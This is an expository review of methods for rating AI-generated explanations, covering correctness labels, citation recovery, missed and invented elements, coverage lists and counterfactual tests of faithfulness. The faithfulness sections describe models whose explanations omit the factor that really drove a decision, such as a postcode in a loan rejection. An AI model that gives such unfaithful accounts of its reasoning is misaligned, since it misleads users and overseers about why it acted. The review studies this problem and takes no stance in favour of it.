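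Raters can mark each wrong sentence as well as give a verdict, which shows how many errors there are and where. They would still need to know whether "wrong" means that a sentence doesn't match the source, is false or is poorly supported.

### 1,756 explanations of program repairs

*Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies in which people used expert knowledge to judge whole explanations as correct or incorrect. The researchers collected 1,756 explanations from three systems that use language models to fix bugs. Each system produced a patch, meaning a change to the code, and an explanation of the bug and how to fix it. The researchers wanted human labels to test an automatic detector of incorrect explanations.

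Two annotators with three to five years' experience in programming and program repair completed a tutorial, then judged each explanation independently. A web application showed them the faulty program, the developer's fix, the model's explanation and patch, the bug report, and the tests that triggered the bug. They chose "correct", "incorrect" or "unsure", rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and could add their reasons. If either was unsure or they disagreed, a third annotator with more than five years' experience joined them to discuss the explanation and reach a consensus. Labeling took about three minutes per label, or 178 hours in total. That total covers only two labels per explanation, so it apparently excludes the discussions.

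They judged 69.3% of the explanations incorrect.

| System | Language model | Explanations | Incorrect | Share incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkRepair | CodeLlama 13B | 431 | 377 | 87.5% |
| MORepair | CodeLlama 13B | 614 | 434 | 70.7% |
| ReInFix | GPT-4o | 711 | 406 | 57.1% |
| All | | 1,756 | 1,217 | 69.3% |

These rates come from language models released in 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about the best current ones. They also vary with the bugs tested. MORepair's share was 79.4% on Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs used to test all three systems, but 63.4% on MORepair's other test sets.

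An explanation labelled "incorrect" can still be partly accurate, as one of ThinkRepair's was. The bug was in a function for generating random strings, which failed to check whether its list of permitted characters was empty. According to ThinkRepair's explanation, the bug was in a different line, which checked whether two values were both zero when it should have checked whether either was. The explanation described the code accurately and supported ThinkRepair's patch, which changed "and" to "or" in that line, but it was labelled "incorrect" because it was wrong about the cause of the bug.

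Judging the cause correctly matters because tests can miss a bad repair. In one case, ThinkRepair wrote that a function was wrong to return the current segment of text when there was only one segment. Returning it was right, but the function first needed to check that the segment existed. ThinkRepair's patch passed every available test but was incorrect, and its explanation contained the mistake the tests had missed.

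The developer's fix gave annotators a reference answer for the repair, but not for the explanation. They could see which lines the developer had changed, but had to work out why the change was needed and what a good explanation would include. A bug can also have more than one valid fix, so annotators who relied too heavily on the developer's version might have rejected a sound explanation of a different fix. Still, seeing the fix made their task easier than that of a programmer who uses such a system on a bug that has not been fixed. Nguyen Tung and colleagues report good agreement between annotators but acknowledge that a small portion of the labels are wrong.

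### Restoring removed citations

When an explanation cites its evidence, researchers can test part of its correctness without asking for a correctness score at all. Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, introduced a method called citation masking and recovery. They had language models explain why claims in the news or on social media were true or false, citing numbered passages of evidence. The method then works as follows:

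1. The researchers choose one passage and delete its number wherever the explanation cites it.
2. Raters see the claim, the verdict, all the evidence and the altered explanation, with the chosen passage highlighted.
3. They select every sentence that ought to cite this passage, or answer that none should.
4. The researchers compare the selection with the model's original citations.

Precision P is the share of selected sentences that originally cited the passage, and recall R is the share of the original citing sentences that the rater found. The score combines them:

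$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

One claim was that Facebook would donate a dollar each time someone shared a photograph of a sick boy. If only one sentence of the explanation originally cited the passage that denies this, and a rater selected that sentence and one other, precision would be 0.5, recall would be 1 and the score would be 0.67. The model's citations are the answer key, so nobody has to write a reference explanation.

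Xing and colleagues had five raters assess each of 100 claims. They recruited 68 crowd workers after a series of pilots and included control questions with known answers. In some of these, they had removed the citing sentence, so the right response was that no sentence fitted. They excluded workers who got fewer than 70% of the control questions right.

GPT-4 did best, with an average score of 0.74 when it chose the evidence itself and 0.63 when people chose the evidence. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.53 and LLaMA 2 scored 0.49, regardless of who chose it.

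Raters had checked only one passage per explanation, so the researchers also had GPT-4 check every passage. This reversed the effect of the evidence, with GPT-4's explanations scoring 0.67 with evidence chosen by people and 0.60 with its own. Xing and colleagues report that, even with evidence chosen by people, only 31% of GPT-4's explanations cited their sources accurately throughout. But their threshold for accuracy was a score of 0.6, which the Facebook example would pass despite the extra sentence. The share also varied from 19% to 66% when other language models did the rating, so the 31% is a rough estimate.

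Citation recovery tests only whether an explanation's citations lead to the right evidence. It doesn't test whether the evidence is true, as Xing and colleagues point out, or whether the explanation justifies the verdict. It may also miss a sentence that misstates its evidence. If a model wrote that Facebook donates money for shares and cited the passage that contradicts this, raters might well restore the citation because the subject is the same. A sound explanation could also score badly if raters confused two passages with similar information.

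Xing and colleagues also asked raters to rate from 0 to 100 how helpful each explanation was in clarifying whether the claim was true. With evidence chosen by people, GPT-3.5's explanations averaged 72 and GPT-4's 67, although GPT-4's citations were more accurate.

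## Counting missed and invented elements

A correctness score of 4 shows that something is wrong with an explanation, but not whether something is missing or invented. Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li therefore also had raters count four kinds of error: entities and relations in the rule that the explanation omits, and entities and relations in the explanation that aren't in the rule.

### Missed and invented elements as sets

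Let S be the set of elements in the source that an explanation ought to contain, and let E be the set of elements that the explanation states. Then

$$\text{missed} = S \setminus E, \qquad \text{invented} = E \setminus S,$$

where the backslash means "in the first set but not in the second". Two shares go with these sets, with vertical bars for the number of elements:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|S \cap E|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{support} = \frac{|S \cap E|}{|E|}.$$

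Coverage is the share of the source's elements that appear in the explanation, and support is the share of the explanation's elements that come from the source. Xing and colleagues computed the same two measures, recall and precision, for citations.

The Luxury Resort rule has five elements: two relations, two constant entities and the variable ?a. GPT-4o mini's explanation states all five, if the rater accepts "is a" as stating the accommodation type. A model could instead have invented an element, "spa hotel", by writing, "If an accommodation is a luxury resort or a spa hotel, then it is high-end."

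| Element | In the rule | In the explanation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accommodation (?a) | Yes | Yes | |
| Accommodation type | Yes | Yes | |
| Luxury Resort | Yes | Yes | |
| Price range | Yes | No | One missed relation |
| High end | Yes | Yes | |
| Spa hotel | No | Yes | One invented entity |

The explanation contains four of the rule's five elements, so its coverage is 0.8. Four of the explanation's five elements come from the rule, so its support is also 0.8.

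Even this small example requires judgement. A lenient rater might say that "high-end" implies a price range and count no missed relation. A strict rater might find a missed entity in Gemini's "Luxury resorts are in the high-end price range", because the sentence never mentions an accommodation as such. Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li's definitions refer to what an explanation states and don't specify whether an implied element counts. Invented elements can be just as hard to count. The phrase "a luxury resort in the Maldives", for example, would have added both an entity (the Maldives) and a relation (location).

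For longer texts, researchers usually split each sentence into single facts before counting, but the splitting can introduce errors. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), experts checked 469 facts that an automatic method had extracted from 200 sentences. They found 96.4% of the facts faithful to the sentence and 96.0% complete, but only 90.5% free of redundancy. If two extracted facts overlap, a rater may count the same mistake twice.

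Raw counts are misleading when lengths differ. An explanation that misses one element of a five-element rule has a coverage of 0.8, while one that misses one element of a 20-element program description has a coverage of 0.95, yet both have one missed element. Raw counts of inventions also favour short explanations, which have less room for them, and an empty explanation would have none. Coverage has the opposite weakness, because a model can raise it by reciting everything in the source along with plenty that isn't there, so researchers need both shares.

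They can also combine the two kinds of error. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), which tested whether language models could name the authors of 9,108 academic papers, divides the number of missed and invented names by the number of distinct names in either list:

$$\frac{|S \setminus E| + |E \setminus S|}{|S \cup E|}.$$

With three correct names, five invented ones and none missing, the rate is 5/8, or 0.625. With three correct names, none invented and two missing, it is 2/5, or 0.4. The altered hotel explanation would score 2/6, or 0.33. This rate gives omissions and inventions equal weight, which is reasonable for a list of authors. In an explanation of a medical decision, though, an invented test result could do far more harm than an omitted detail. *Dreaming Up Authors* also reports the two kinds of error separately, as Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li do.

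### The three phases of Rule2Text

Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li ran their study in three phases, each with three raters and 100 rules. In every phase, the prompt explained how Freebase writes its labels. According to their longer paper, the raters did not know which model had written an explanation. They also met to discuss a random sample of their scores and corrected occasional mistakes.

In Phase 1, the researchers tested whether a model explains rules better after seeing examples. The rules came from FB15k-237, a small benchmark version of Freebase. AMIE had found 6,320 rules in it, and the researchers took the 100 with the highest head coverage, which is the share of known facts about the relation in a rule's head that the rule correctly predicts. For the Luxury Resort rule, head coverage would be the share of all price-range facts in the graph that pair a luxury resort with high-end prices.

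GPT-3.5 Turbo explained each rule twice, once without examples and once after seeing two rules with explanations. Raters saw the rule, a concrete instance of it and both explanations. They chose the explanation that better captured the rule's meaning, or the more natural one if both were equally accurate, and scored only their choice. The published averages leave out scores from raters who were outvoted on the choice.

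**Phase 2** tested a prompt that listed what type of thing each variable stood for, because the researchers had noticed that the model often failed to identify this. They took 50 rules from each of two much larger versions of Freebase, one with mediated relations and the other with concatenated ones. A concatenated label can have six parts, like the one that connects the Dallas Cowboys football team to the player Tony Romo. GPT-3.5 Turbo explained each rule with the basic prompt and again with the new one. This time raters scored both explanations.

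**Phase 3** reused the rules from phase 2 with a prompt that led the model through five steps: identify the parts of the rule, choose the most fitting type for each variable, interpret each atom, work out what the whole rule implies, and write a concise explanation. The prompt included two worked examples. This phase added GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash alongside GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raters no longer counted errors.

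The table gives the averages per explanation. The totals are sums of the four counts.

| Phase, model and prompt | Missed entities | Missed relations | Invented entities | Invented relations | Total | Correctness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, GPT-3.5 Turbo, no examples | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 4.40 | 4.69 |
| 1, GPT-3.5 Turbo, two examples | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 4.32 | 4.64 |
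| 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo, basic prompt | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 3.94 | 4.12 |
| 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo, variable types | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 4.21 | 4.19 |
| 3, GPT-3.5 Turbo, five steps | – | – | – | – | – | 4.28 | 4.26 |
| 3, GPT-4o mini, five steps | – | – | – | – | – | 4.45 | 4.53 |
| 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, five steps | – | – | – | – | – | 4.67 | 4.70 |

Examples made little difference in phase 1. Raters preferred the explanation written without them for 51 rules and the one written with them for 49. Correctness dropped between the first two phases, but the rules were different and the phase 1 averages cover only the explanation that raters preferred for each rule, so the drop doesn't mean that the model got worse.

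Listing the variables' types raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average correctness rating by 0.27, while moving to five steps added only 0.07. For rules with mediated relations, the average fell from 4.36 to 4.13 with the five steps. Changing the model had a larger effect, especially on the difficult rules.

| Rules in phase 3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two atoms | 4.38 | 4.52 | 4.80 |
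| Three atoms | 4.22 | 4.42 | 4.61 |
| Simple relations | 4.40 | 4.50 | 4.70 |
| Mediated relations | 4.13 | 4.24 | 4.69 |
| Concatenated relations | 4.10 | 4.50 | 4.63 |

These are averages for correctness. Gemini's lowest, 4.61, is above GPT-3.5 Turbo's highest.

### Whether the errors were negligible

Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li describe the number of missed and invented elements in phase 1 as "negligible", and give that as their reason for not counting them in phase 3. But the four counts in phase 1 add up to 0.53 errors per explanation. The rules being explained had at most three atoms, and most such rules fit into a sentence.

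"Negligible" is a fair description of the omissions. The Luxury Resort rule has five elements, and a rule with three relations and three variables has six. Raters found 0.14 missed elements per explanation, which would be less than 3% of the elements in rules of that size. Inventions were more common, at 0.39 per explanation. If the explanations had about as many elements as the rules, around 6% or 7% of what they stated was invented. That may be tolerable in a draft that an expert will check, but a newcomer who can't read the rule can't tell which explanations to distrust.

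The published averages also don't show how the errors were distributed, so it would have been useful to report the share of explanations with no errors.

The sample probably made the model look somewhat better than it was, because raters counted errors only in the explanation they preferred from each pair. But they don't seem to have chosen mainly on the basis of these errors. When all three raters preferred the same explanation, it averaged 0.63 errors, compared with 0.44 when they were split.

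Invented elements are hardest to call "negligible" in explanations of rules with concatenated relations. In phase 2, these explanations contained 0.50 invented elements on average with the basic prompt and 0.45 with variable types, compared with 0.26 and 0.31 for rules with simple relations. An average over all rules hides this difference. Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li had observed in phase 1 that most inventions came from relation labels, particularly concatenated ones, because the model added entities or relations to make sense of a long label.

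Raw counts also exaggerate the difference between shorter and longer rules, because longer rules have more relations to miss. With the basic prompt, raters found 0.04 missed relations per explanation of a two-atom rule and 0.13 per explanation of a three-atom rule, more than three times as many. If no relation occurs twice in a rule, the explanations missed 2% of the relations in two-atom rules and about 4% in three-atom rules, so the longer rules were about twice as hard by this measure.

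The correctness score doesn't fully replace the dropped counts, because its definition doesn't cover additions. A rater could give a 5 to an explanation that contains the whole rule and an invented entity. The results for two-atom rules in phase 2 suggest that something like this happened. When the prompt listed variable types, inventions rose from 0.13 to 0.31 per explanation, yet average correctness also rose slightly, from 4.22 to 4.25. Gemini's correctness score of 4.67 in phase 3 is therefore good evidence that its explanations covered the rules and kept their logic, but weaker evidence that they added nothing.

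### Errors that the counts miss

"High-end accommodation is a luxury resort" reverses the Luxury Resort rule, but it scores zero on all four counts because it contains both of the rule's relations, both constants and the variable, and nothing else. "Luxury resorts are never in the high-end price range" also scores zero on all four counts, although it contradicts the rule.

This is because S and E are sets, which record which elements occur but not how they are connected. Longer rules offer more ways to connect the elements wrongly. Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li mention the inference that if a woman is a child's mother, her husband is probably the child's father. Written as a rule, this has three relations (mother, husband and father) and three variables. "If a man is a child's father, his wife is the child's mother" is a different inference with the same six elements, so all four counts are again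 zero.

One remedy is to count connections as well. A protocol could list "luxury resort implies high-end prices" as a further element of the rule. The reversed explanation would then have one missed element and one invented element, "high-end prices imply a luxury resort". A second remedy is to keep a correctness score alongside the counts, as Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li did in the first two phases, since a reversed rule should score badly for correctness.

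In phase 2, correctness rose when the prompt listed the variables' types, but the total number of counted errors hardly changed, from 0.47 to 0.46, because missed elements fell from 0.16 to 0.12 while inventions rose from 0.31 to 0.34. Much of the improvement raters saw must have been in something they weren't counting, probably how the explanations described the variables and connected them to the rest of the rule. The counts did reflect part of the improvement for three-atom rules, which gained the most in correctness. Their total fell from 0.64 to 0.50.

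The total of 0.46 depends on a row of figures that can't all be right. The published averages for missed elements when the prompt includes variable types are as follows.

| Rules | Missed entities | Missed relations |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Two atoms | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Three atoms | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Every rule in the study has two or three atoms, so the average for all rules must lie between the averages for the two groups, but the reported average is below both. The longer paper repeats these figures.

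The two-atom figures for missed entities and missed relations are probably wrong. The perplexity averages fit together only if about 36 of the 100 rules had two atoms. With that split, the two-atom figures would imply overall averages of about 0.16 missed entities and 0.20 missed relations, and the total would be 0.70. But when the same results are divided by type of relation, no average is above 0.06 for missed entities or 0.11 for missed relations, which fits the overall figures of 0.05 and 0.07. The two-atom figures may have a misplaced decimal point, since 0.031 and 0.041 would fit. If the two-atom figures are wrong, the comparison of 0.47 with 0.46 stands.

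Counting also works poorly for elements that are present but slightly wrong. In a later test, Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li removed the variable types from the prompt and had Gemini 2.0 Flash infer them from three random instances of each rule. Its explanations of the same 100 rules averaged 4.53 for correctness. For one rule about competitors in sporting tournaments, all three instances were about tennis, so the model inferred the type "tennis player" instead of "professional athlete". An explanation based on that type would mention the variable, so one rater might count no error. Another might count "tennis player" as an invented entity and the athlete as a missed one. Neither count would show that the explanation is too narrow.

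### When raters need a list of what to include

Unlike a rule, a medical question, a photograph or a news claim doesn't come with its own list of elements. It contains far more than any explanation should mention, and it may lack some of what the explanation needs. Someone therefore has to decide what S contains before anyone can count the missing elements. The resulting list is a partial reference answer, since it specifies some of the content of a good explanation but none of the wording.

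The simplest lists of elements to count come from the form of the task. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024) had two early models, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, explain the answers to multiple-choice questions with five options. Raters with a master's degree or doctorate in medicine or healthcare ticked each option that the explanation had sufficiently and convincingly shown to be right or wrong. The number of ticks was the completeness score. Over 30 questions with three raters each, GPT-4 averaged 3.35 of the five options (67%) and PaLM 2 averaged 2.67 (53%).

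The models were much closer on correctness, at 4.45 and 4.35 out of 5, so the completeness count revealed a difference that the correctness score did not. To count as covered, an option had to be explained convincingly, not just mentioned. Chen and colleagues observed that PaLM 2 discussed every option but often described it without explaining why it was right or wrong, for example by defining hypokalemia as a low level of potassium in the blood. Counting mentions would have given such explanations full coverage. Requiring a convincing explanation made the ratings more subjective, which is partly why Chen and colleagues measured agreement for correctness and relevance but not for completeness.

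Without a list, raters have to decide what matters. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, repeated an earlier study in which three people ranked explanations of fact-checking verdicts by coverage. The instructions defined coverage as containing important, salient information and not missing any important points. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26 in the original study and 0.35 in the repeat. Although individual raters often disagreed, both groups on average ranked the human-written explanations first and put the two models in the same order.

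Agreement may have been low partly because the raters' spreadsheet did not include the fact-checkers' full report. According to the instructions, each row contained a claim, its verdict and three explanations. A rater could notice a missing point only if another explanation included it or the rater already knew it.

Showing raters the evidence doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), also a chapter of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, models explained why they were unsure about a claim. Twelve people saw the claim and two pieces of evidence and ranked three explanations by coverage, among other qualities. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). On one collection of claims, W for coverage was 0.49 in one group of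 raters and 0.11 in the other. On a collection of health claims, it was below 0.03 in both groups.

The same study also measured coverage with a list. An automatic procedure picked three pairs of phrases from the claim and the evidence that agreed or conflicted and seemed to influence the model's uncertainty. The researchers computed the share of these pairs that an explanation mentioned, which is coverage, and the share of the pairs it mentioned that weren't on the list, which is one minus support. They tried two versions of their method on the model Qwen2.5-14B. The second version directed the model's attention to the listed phrases and raised coverage from 0.33 to 0.44 on health claims and from 0.20 to 0.28 on the others. People ranked the two versions almost the same on coverage, with averages of 1.78 and 1.76. The researchers suggest that the first version may have included points that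 people considered important but that weren't on the list.

A measure of coverage is therefore only as good as its list. Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026), in *ExCritique*, provide a recent example with explanations of answers about images. Their measure, Concept Attribution, works in two steps:

1. A language model, GPT-5.4, looks at the image, the question and the answer options and lists up to seven visible facts that help to answer the question.
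2. The same model checks whether the explanation mentions each fact. Paraphrases and clear implications count, but contradictions and merely related words do not.

If C is the list and M(c) is 1 when the explanation mentions fact c and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_{c \in C} M(c)}{|C|}.$$

Hossain and colleagues added this measure because existing ones checked the explanation's claims against the image, which can reveal invented elements but not missed ones. Their tool displays the list and the matching passages so that people can check the score.

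One of their examples shows the same weakness as the reversed rule. The question was about the relationship between a cow and some sheep, and the correct answer was that they compete. The model answered that the relationship was symbiotic, and its explanation also discussed competition. The explanation got a perfect 1.0 for coverage because it mentioned the animals. The instructions for making the list call for phrases that keep essential relations, such as which way a fork is pointing, but they allow only what is directly visible, and competition for grass isn't visible in a photograph.

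The 16 machine learning researchers and practitioners who tried the tool had similar complaints. One found the listed concepts vague, another wanted to weight them by relevance, and a third pointed out that a useful explanation may need common sense that a list of visible facts leaves out.

A partial list also makes inventions harder to identify. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models' long answers about research papers with answers written by experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro left out 68 pieces of information that the experts had included and added 51 that they had not. If the experts' answers were used as the list, all 51 additions would count as inventions, but the researchers checked them against the papers and found that every one was supported. For the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, 62 of 64 additions were supported.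 Raters can use such a list to find omissions, but they need to check additions against the source.

### Leaving things out on purpose

Counting omissions as errors assumes that an explanation should contain everything on the list. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, draw on research in psychology and philosophy that suggests otherwise. People usually explain an event by giving one or two causes that are important, surprising or recent, and their listeners don't expect a full account. Someone explaining why eating less beef helps the climate may mention methane and leave out deforestation, and nobody would mention the electricity used by cattle fences. People also leave out what the listener already knows, as in "He wears shorts because he is in Malta", which doesn't mention that Malta is warm.

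Language models seem to have learned to explain selectively. Three raters examined GPT-4's responses to 200 instructions and agreed by majority that 137 contained an explanation. In Kunz and Kuhlmann's results table, 79 of these explanations were selective, although their text gives the number as 61. For questions of fact and requests for lists, 64 of 81 explanations were selective, compared with 4 of 19 for mathematics. The raters judged whether each explanation listed contributing factors, so their answers show that GPT-4 often named some factors, but not how many it omitted or whether it omitted the right ones.

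Readers may also prefer a text that covers less. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) compared two systems that write reports with references. On 13 of 17 topics, assessors preferred the system whose reports covered fewer of the required items. Its reports were shorter, averaging 805 words and 17 references, compared with 951 and 29 for the other system. The researchers consider ease of reading a plausible reason for the preference but did not establish that it was the cause.

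The objection is weak for explanations of rules. Each atom in the body of a rule is a condition, and leaving one out changes what the rule claims. If an explanation of the rule about fathers left out the marriage, readers couldn't tell which man the rule is about. A writer can state the conditions briefly, as in "a mother's husband is probably the father", but can't leave any out. The same is true of many explanations of programs and proofs, which is consistent with the low rate of selective explanations in mathematics.

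For open sources, the objection is right about long, undifferentiated lists, but researchers can answer it by changing the list. S should contain what the explanation ought to include for a particular reader and purpose, and the electricity for cattle fences doesn't belong on it. Where some elements matter more than others, researchers can weight them. *Beyond Precision* (2026) does this for long factual answers, so that a missing core detail of someone's life lowers the score more than a missing minor one. If w(s) is the weight of element s, a weighted coverage can take the form

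$$\frac{\sum_{s \in S \cap E} w(s)}{\sum_{s \in S} w(s)}.$$

Suppose the price range relation in the Luxury Resort rule has a weight of 3 and each of the other four elements has a weight of 1. An explanation that misses only the price range has coverage of 4/7, or 0.57, while one that misses only the word "accommodation" has coverage of 6/7, or 0.86. Without weights, both would score 0.8.

People may still disagree about what is important when they assign weights, but they have to settle the disagreement before they rate anything. This order matters because raters who begin with the explanation may not notice what it lacks. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants used explanations that showed how much each input had contributed to a prediction, and rated them as less detailed when they also learned from the tool what the explanations could not show. A reader's satisfaction with a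 short explanation is therefore weak evidence that its omissions were harmless.

Some omissions are harmful because the explanation still seems complete. Kunz and Kuhlmann warn that leaving a biased factor out of an explanation can make a biased model look fair. For example, a model might reject a loan application partly because of the applicant's postcode but mention only income in its explanation. A rater with the application form could confirm the income and see the postcode, but would have no way of knowing that the explanation should have mentioned the postcode.

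## Whether an explanation reflects the model's own reasoning

An explanation is faithful if it matches the process that produced the model's answer. The loan explanation that mentioned income but left out the applicant's postcode was unfaithful. Faithfulness differs from correctness, because an unfaithful explanation can still state the applicant's income accurately. It also differs from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader.

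### Why raters can't see faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to stop conflating plausibility with faithfulness, a distinction they credit to Herman (2017) and to Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019). In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will believe it gives the model's real reasons.

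Suppose two banks use different models, one that decides by income and one that decides by postcode. Both models reject an applicant who earns £20,000 and give the same explanation: "The applicant's income of £20,000 is below the cut-off of £25,000." The explanation is faithful for the income model but not for the postcode model. A rater who sees only the application, decision and explanation has no grounds for rating the two differently, and using more raters, or more careful ones, would not help.

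Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that evaluations of faithfulness should not use people's judgements of an explanation's quality, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Helping people with a task does not show that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking highlights and so make better decisions about when to accept an answer, although the highlights are unrelated to the model's reasons.

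According to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), most evaluations of models' explanations of their own answers focus on plausibility. In a study of whether compressing a model harms its explanations, Wang and colleagues measured plausibility and faithfulness separately. They asked 48 people how trustworthy and coherent the explanations were, and tested faithfulness automatically. In one test, they used the examples in the prompt to bias the model towards an answer, and counted an explanation as unfaithful if it did not reflect that bias.

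### Predicting the model's answers

The income model and the postcode model agree about one applicant but would disagree about others. Someone who assumes the explanation is true can predict what the model will do with a changed application, and researchers can then run the model to check the prediction. Researchers call explanations that allow such predictions counterfactually simulatable, where a counterfactual is a changed input.

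Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to measure this for free-form written explanations. Their test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Another language model writes related questions that the explanation might help someone predict.
3. A rater reads the original question, the answer and the explanation, and infers how the model will answer each new question. If the explanation implies no answer, the researchers leave that question out.
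4. The researchers put the new questions to the model and compare its answers with the rater's predictions.

Let C* be the set of changed inputs for which the explanation e implies an answer. For a changed input x′, let h(x′) be the rater's prediction and o(x′) the model's actual output. Precision is the share of predictions that come true:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}[h(x') = o(x')]$$

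The term in the sum is 1 when the prediction matches the output and 0 when it doesn't. The table shows the test applied to the two loan models.

| Changed application | Prediction from the explanation | Income model | Postcode model |
|---|---|---|---|
| £30,000, same postcode | Approve | Approve | Reject |
| £18,000, same postcode | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| £40,000, new postcode | Approve | Approve | Approve |
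| £15,000, new postcode | Reject | Reject | Approve |
| No income given, new postcode | None | Left out | Left out |

Precision is 4/4, or 1, for the income model and 2/4, or 0.5, for the postcode model, although their explanations are identical.

An explanation can be precise but reveal little if it applies only to inputs almost identical to the original. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure generality, which is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of usable changed inputs. One of their similarity measures is the share of distinct words that two inputs have in common, ignoring words such as "can". Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, and the changed inputs are "Can penguins fly?", "Can sparrows fly?" and "Can ostriches fly?" Each pair has three distinct words and shares one, "fly", so the average similarity is 1/3 and generality is 0.67. In the study,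 generality had almost no correlation with precision.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that required several facts. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4, compared with about 50% for guessing. One question was whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 said yes and explained that people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, do not commonly eat pork. It then said pork belly was not hard to find there. A rater who checked the explanation for clarity, truth and support might have given it full marks.

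Other people rated the plausibility of the same explanations. The correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.012, while the correlation between different raters' plausibility scores was 0.388. Raters therefore agreed somewhat on plausibility, but their scores were almost no help in predicting precision. Noise may partly explain the low correlation with precision, since each precision score is based on only a few questions.

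In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked raters directly, "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" The raters, who were trained undergraduates, answered on a seven-point scale and also predicted how the system would classify changed inputs. The explanations were mostly highlighted features, rules and similar cases rather than free text. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. For film reviews, they estimated that moving from a rating of 4 to 5 changed the chance of a correct prediction by between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so a modest relationship is still possible.

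### News summaries and medical advice

A rater can predict a yes or a no, but not the exact wording of a summary. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore used predictions of content instead. GPT-4 Turbo wrote news summaries and medical advice, explained how it had arrived at them, and split each explanation into small units. It also wrote the changed inputs, which were new articles or new patients' questions.

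For news, one unit might be that the summary should include the key event. If the new article is about the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics, its summary should mention the ceremony. Raters checked whether every unit applied to the new article and, if so, which units appeared in the new summary. Precision is the share of units that appeared, so a summary with three of four units scores 0.75. For medical advice, raters looked for the patient details in the new question and the suggested actions in the new advice.

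Three students from a language-processing laboratory at Columbia University rated the explanations for each task, which did not require medical or other specialist knowledge. The plan for each task was to assess 15 explanations written before the output (chain of thought) and 15 written after it (post hoc), each paired with three changed inputs. That made 45 pairs per task for each type of explanation, though the raters did not finish all the news pairs.

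| Task | Explanation | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Before the output | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | After the output | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical advice | Before the output | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical advice | After the output | 0.26 | 0.59 |

Limpijankit and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of raters with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Kappa averaged 0.54 for news, with one pair at only 0.35, and 0.74 for medical advice. Disagreement between raters therefore probably doesn't explain the low medical scores.

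The way the material was prepared is a more likely cause of the low medical scores. GPT-4 Turbo split 96% of the news explanations correctly but only 57% of the medical ones, and in one case it listed a possible cause, heat-induced asthma, as a symptom. For news, 74 of the 76 changed inputs were usable, compared with 52 of 90 for medicine. However, the researchers attribute the low medical scores to the model departing from its explanations, and they confirmed that precision reached 1.00 when they gave the model its original explanation to follow.

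Some of those departures may have been sensible. Limpijankit and colleagues describe a user who has chest pain during exercise and then adds that they recently started taking a supplement high in caffeine. Good advice would change, even though the user still has every symptom mentioned in the original explanation. The explanations also differed in generality partly because the prompts asked for abstract explanations of summaries and specific explanations of medical advice.

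The raters in this study compared lists of units with texts instead of making free predictions. This made the task less subjective, but it did not show how much the explanations would have helped a reader. Even without reading an explanation, most people would expect a news summary to mention the key event.

### Objections and controls

Raters' own knowledge is a problem for any prediction test because it can lead them to right or wrong predictions. Chen and colleagues give the example of an explanation that includes the claim that omnivores can use chopsticks. A rater who knows that pigs are omnivores will predict that the model will answer yes when asked whether pigs can use chopsticks. If the model does not treat pigs as omnivores, it may answer no, and the explanation loses a point even though the answer is consistent with it. Chen and colleagues told raters to follow the explanation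 wherever it was relevant and to use their own knowledge only to fill gaps, which makes the task clearer but does not remove the problem.

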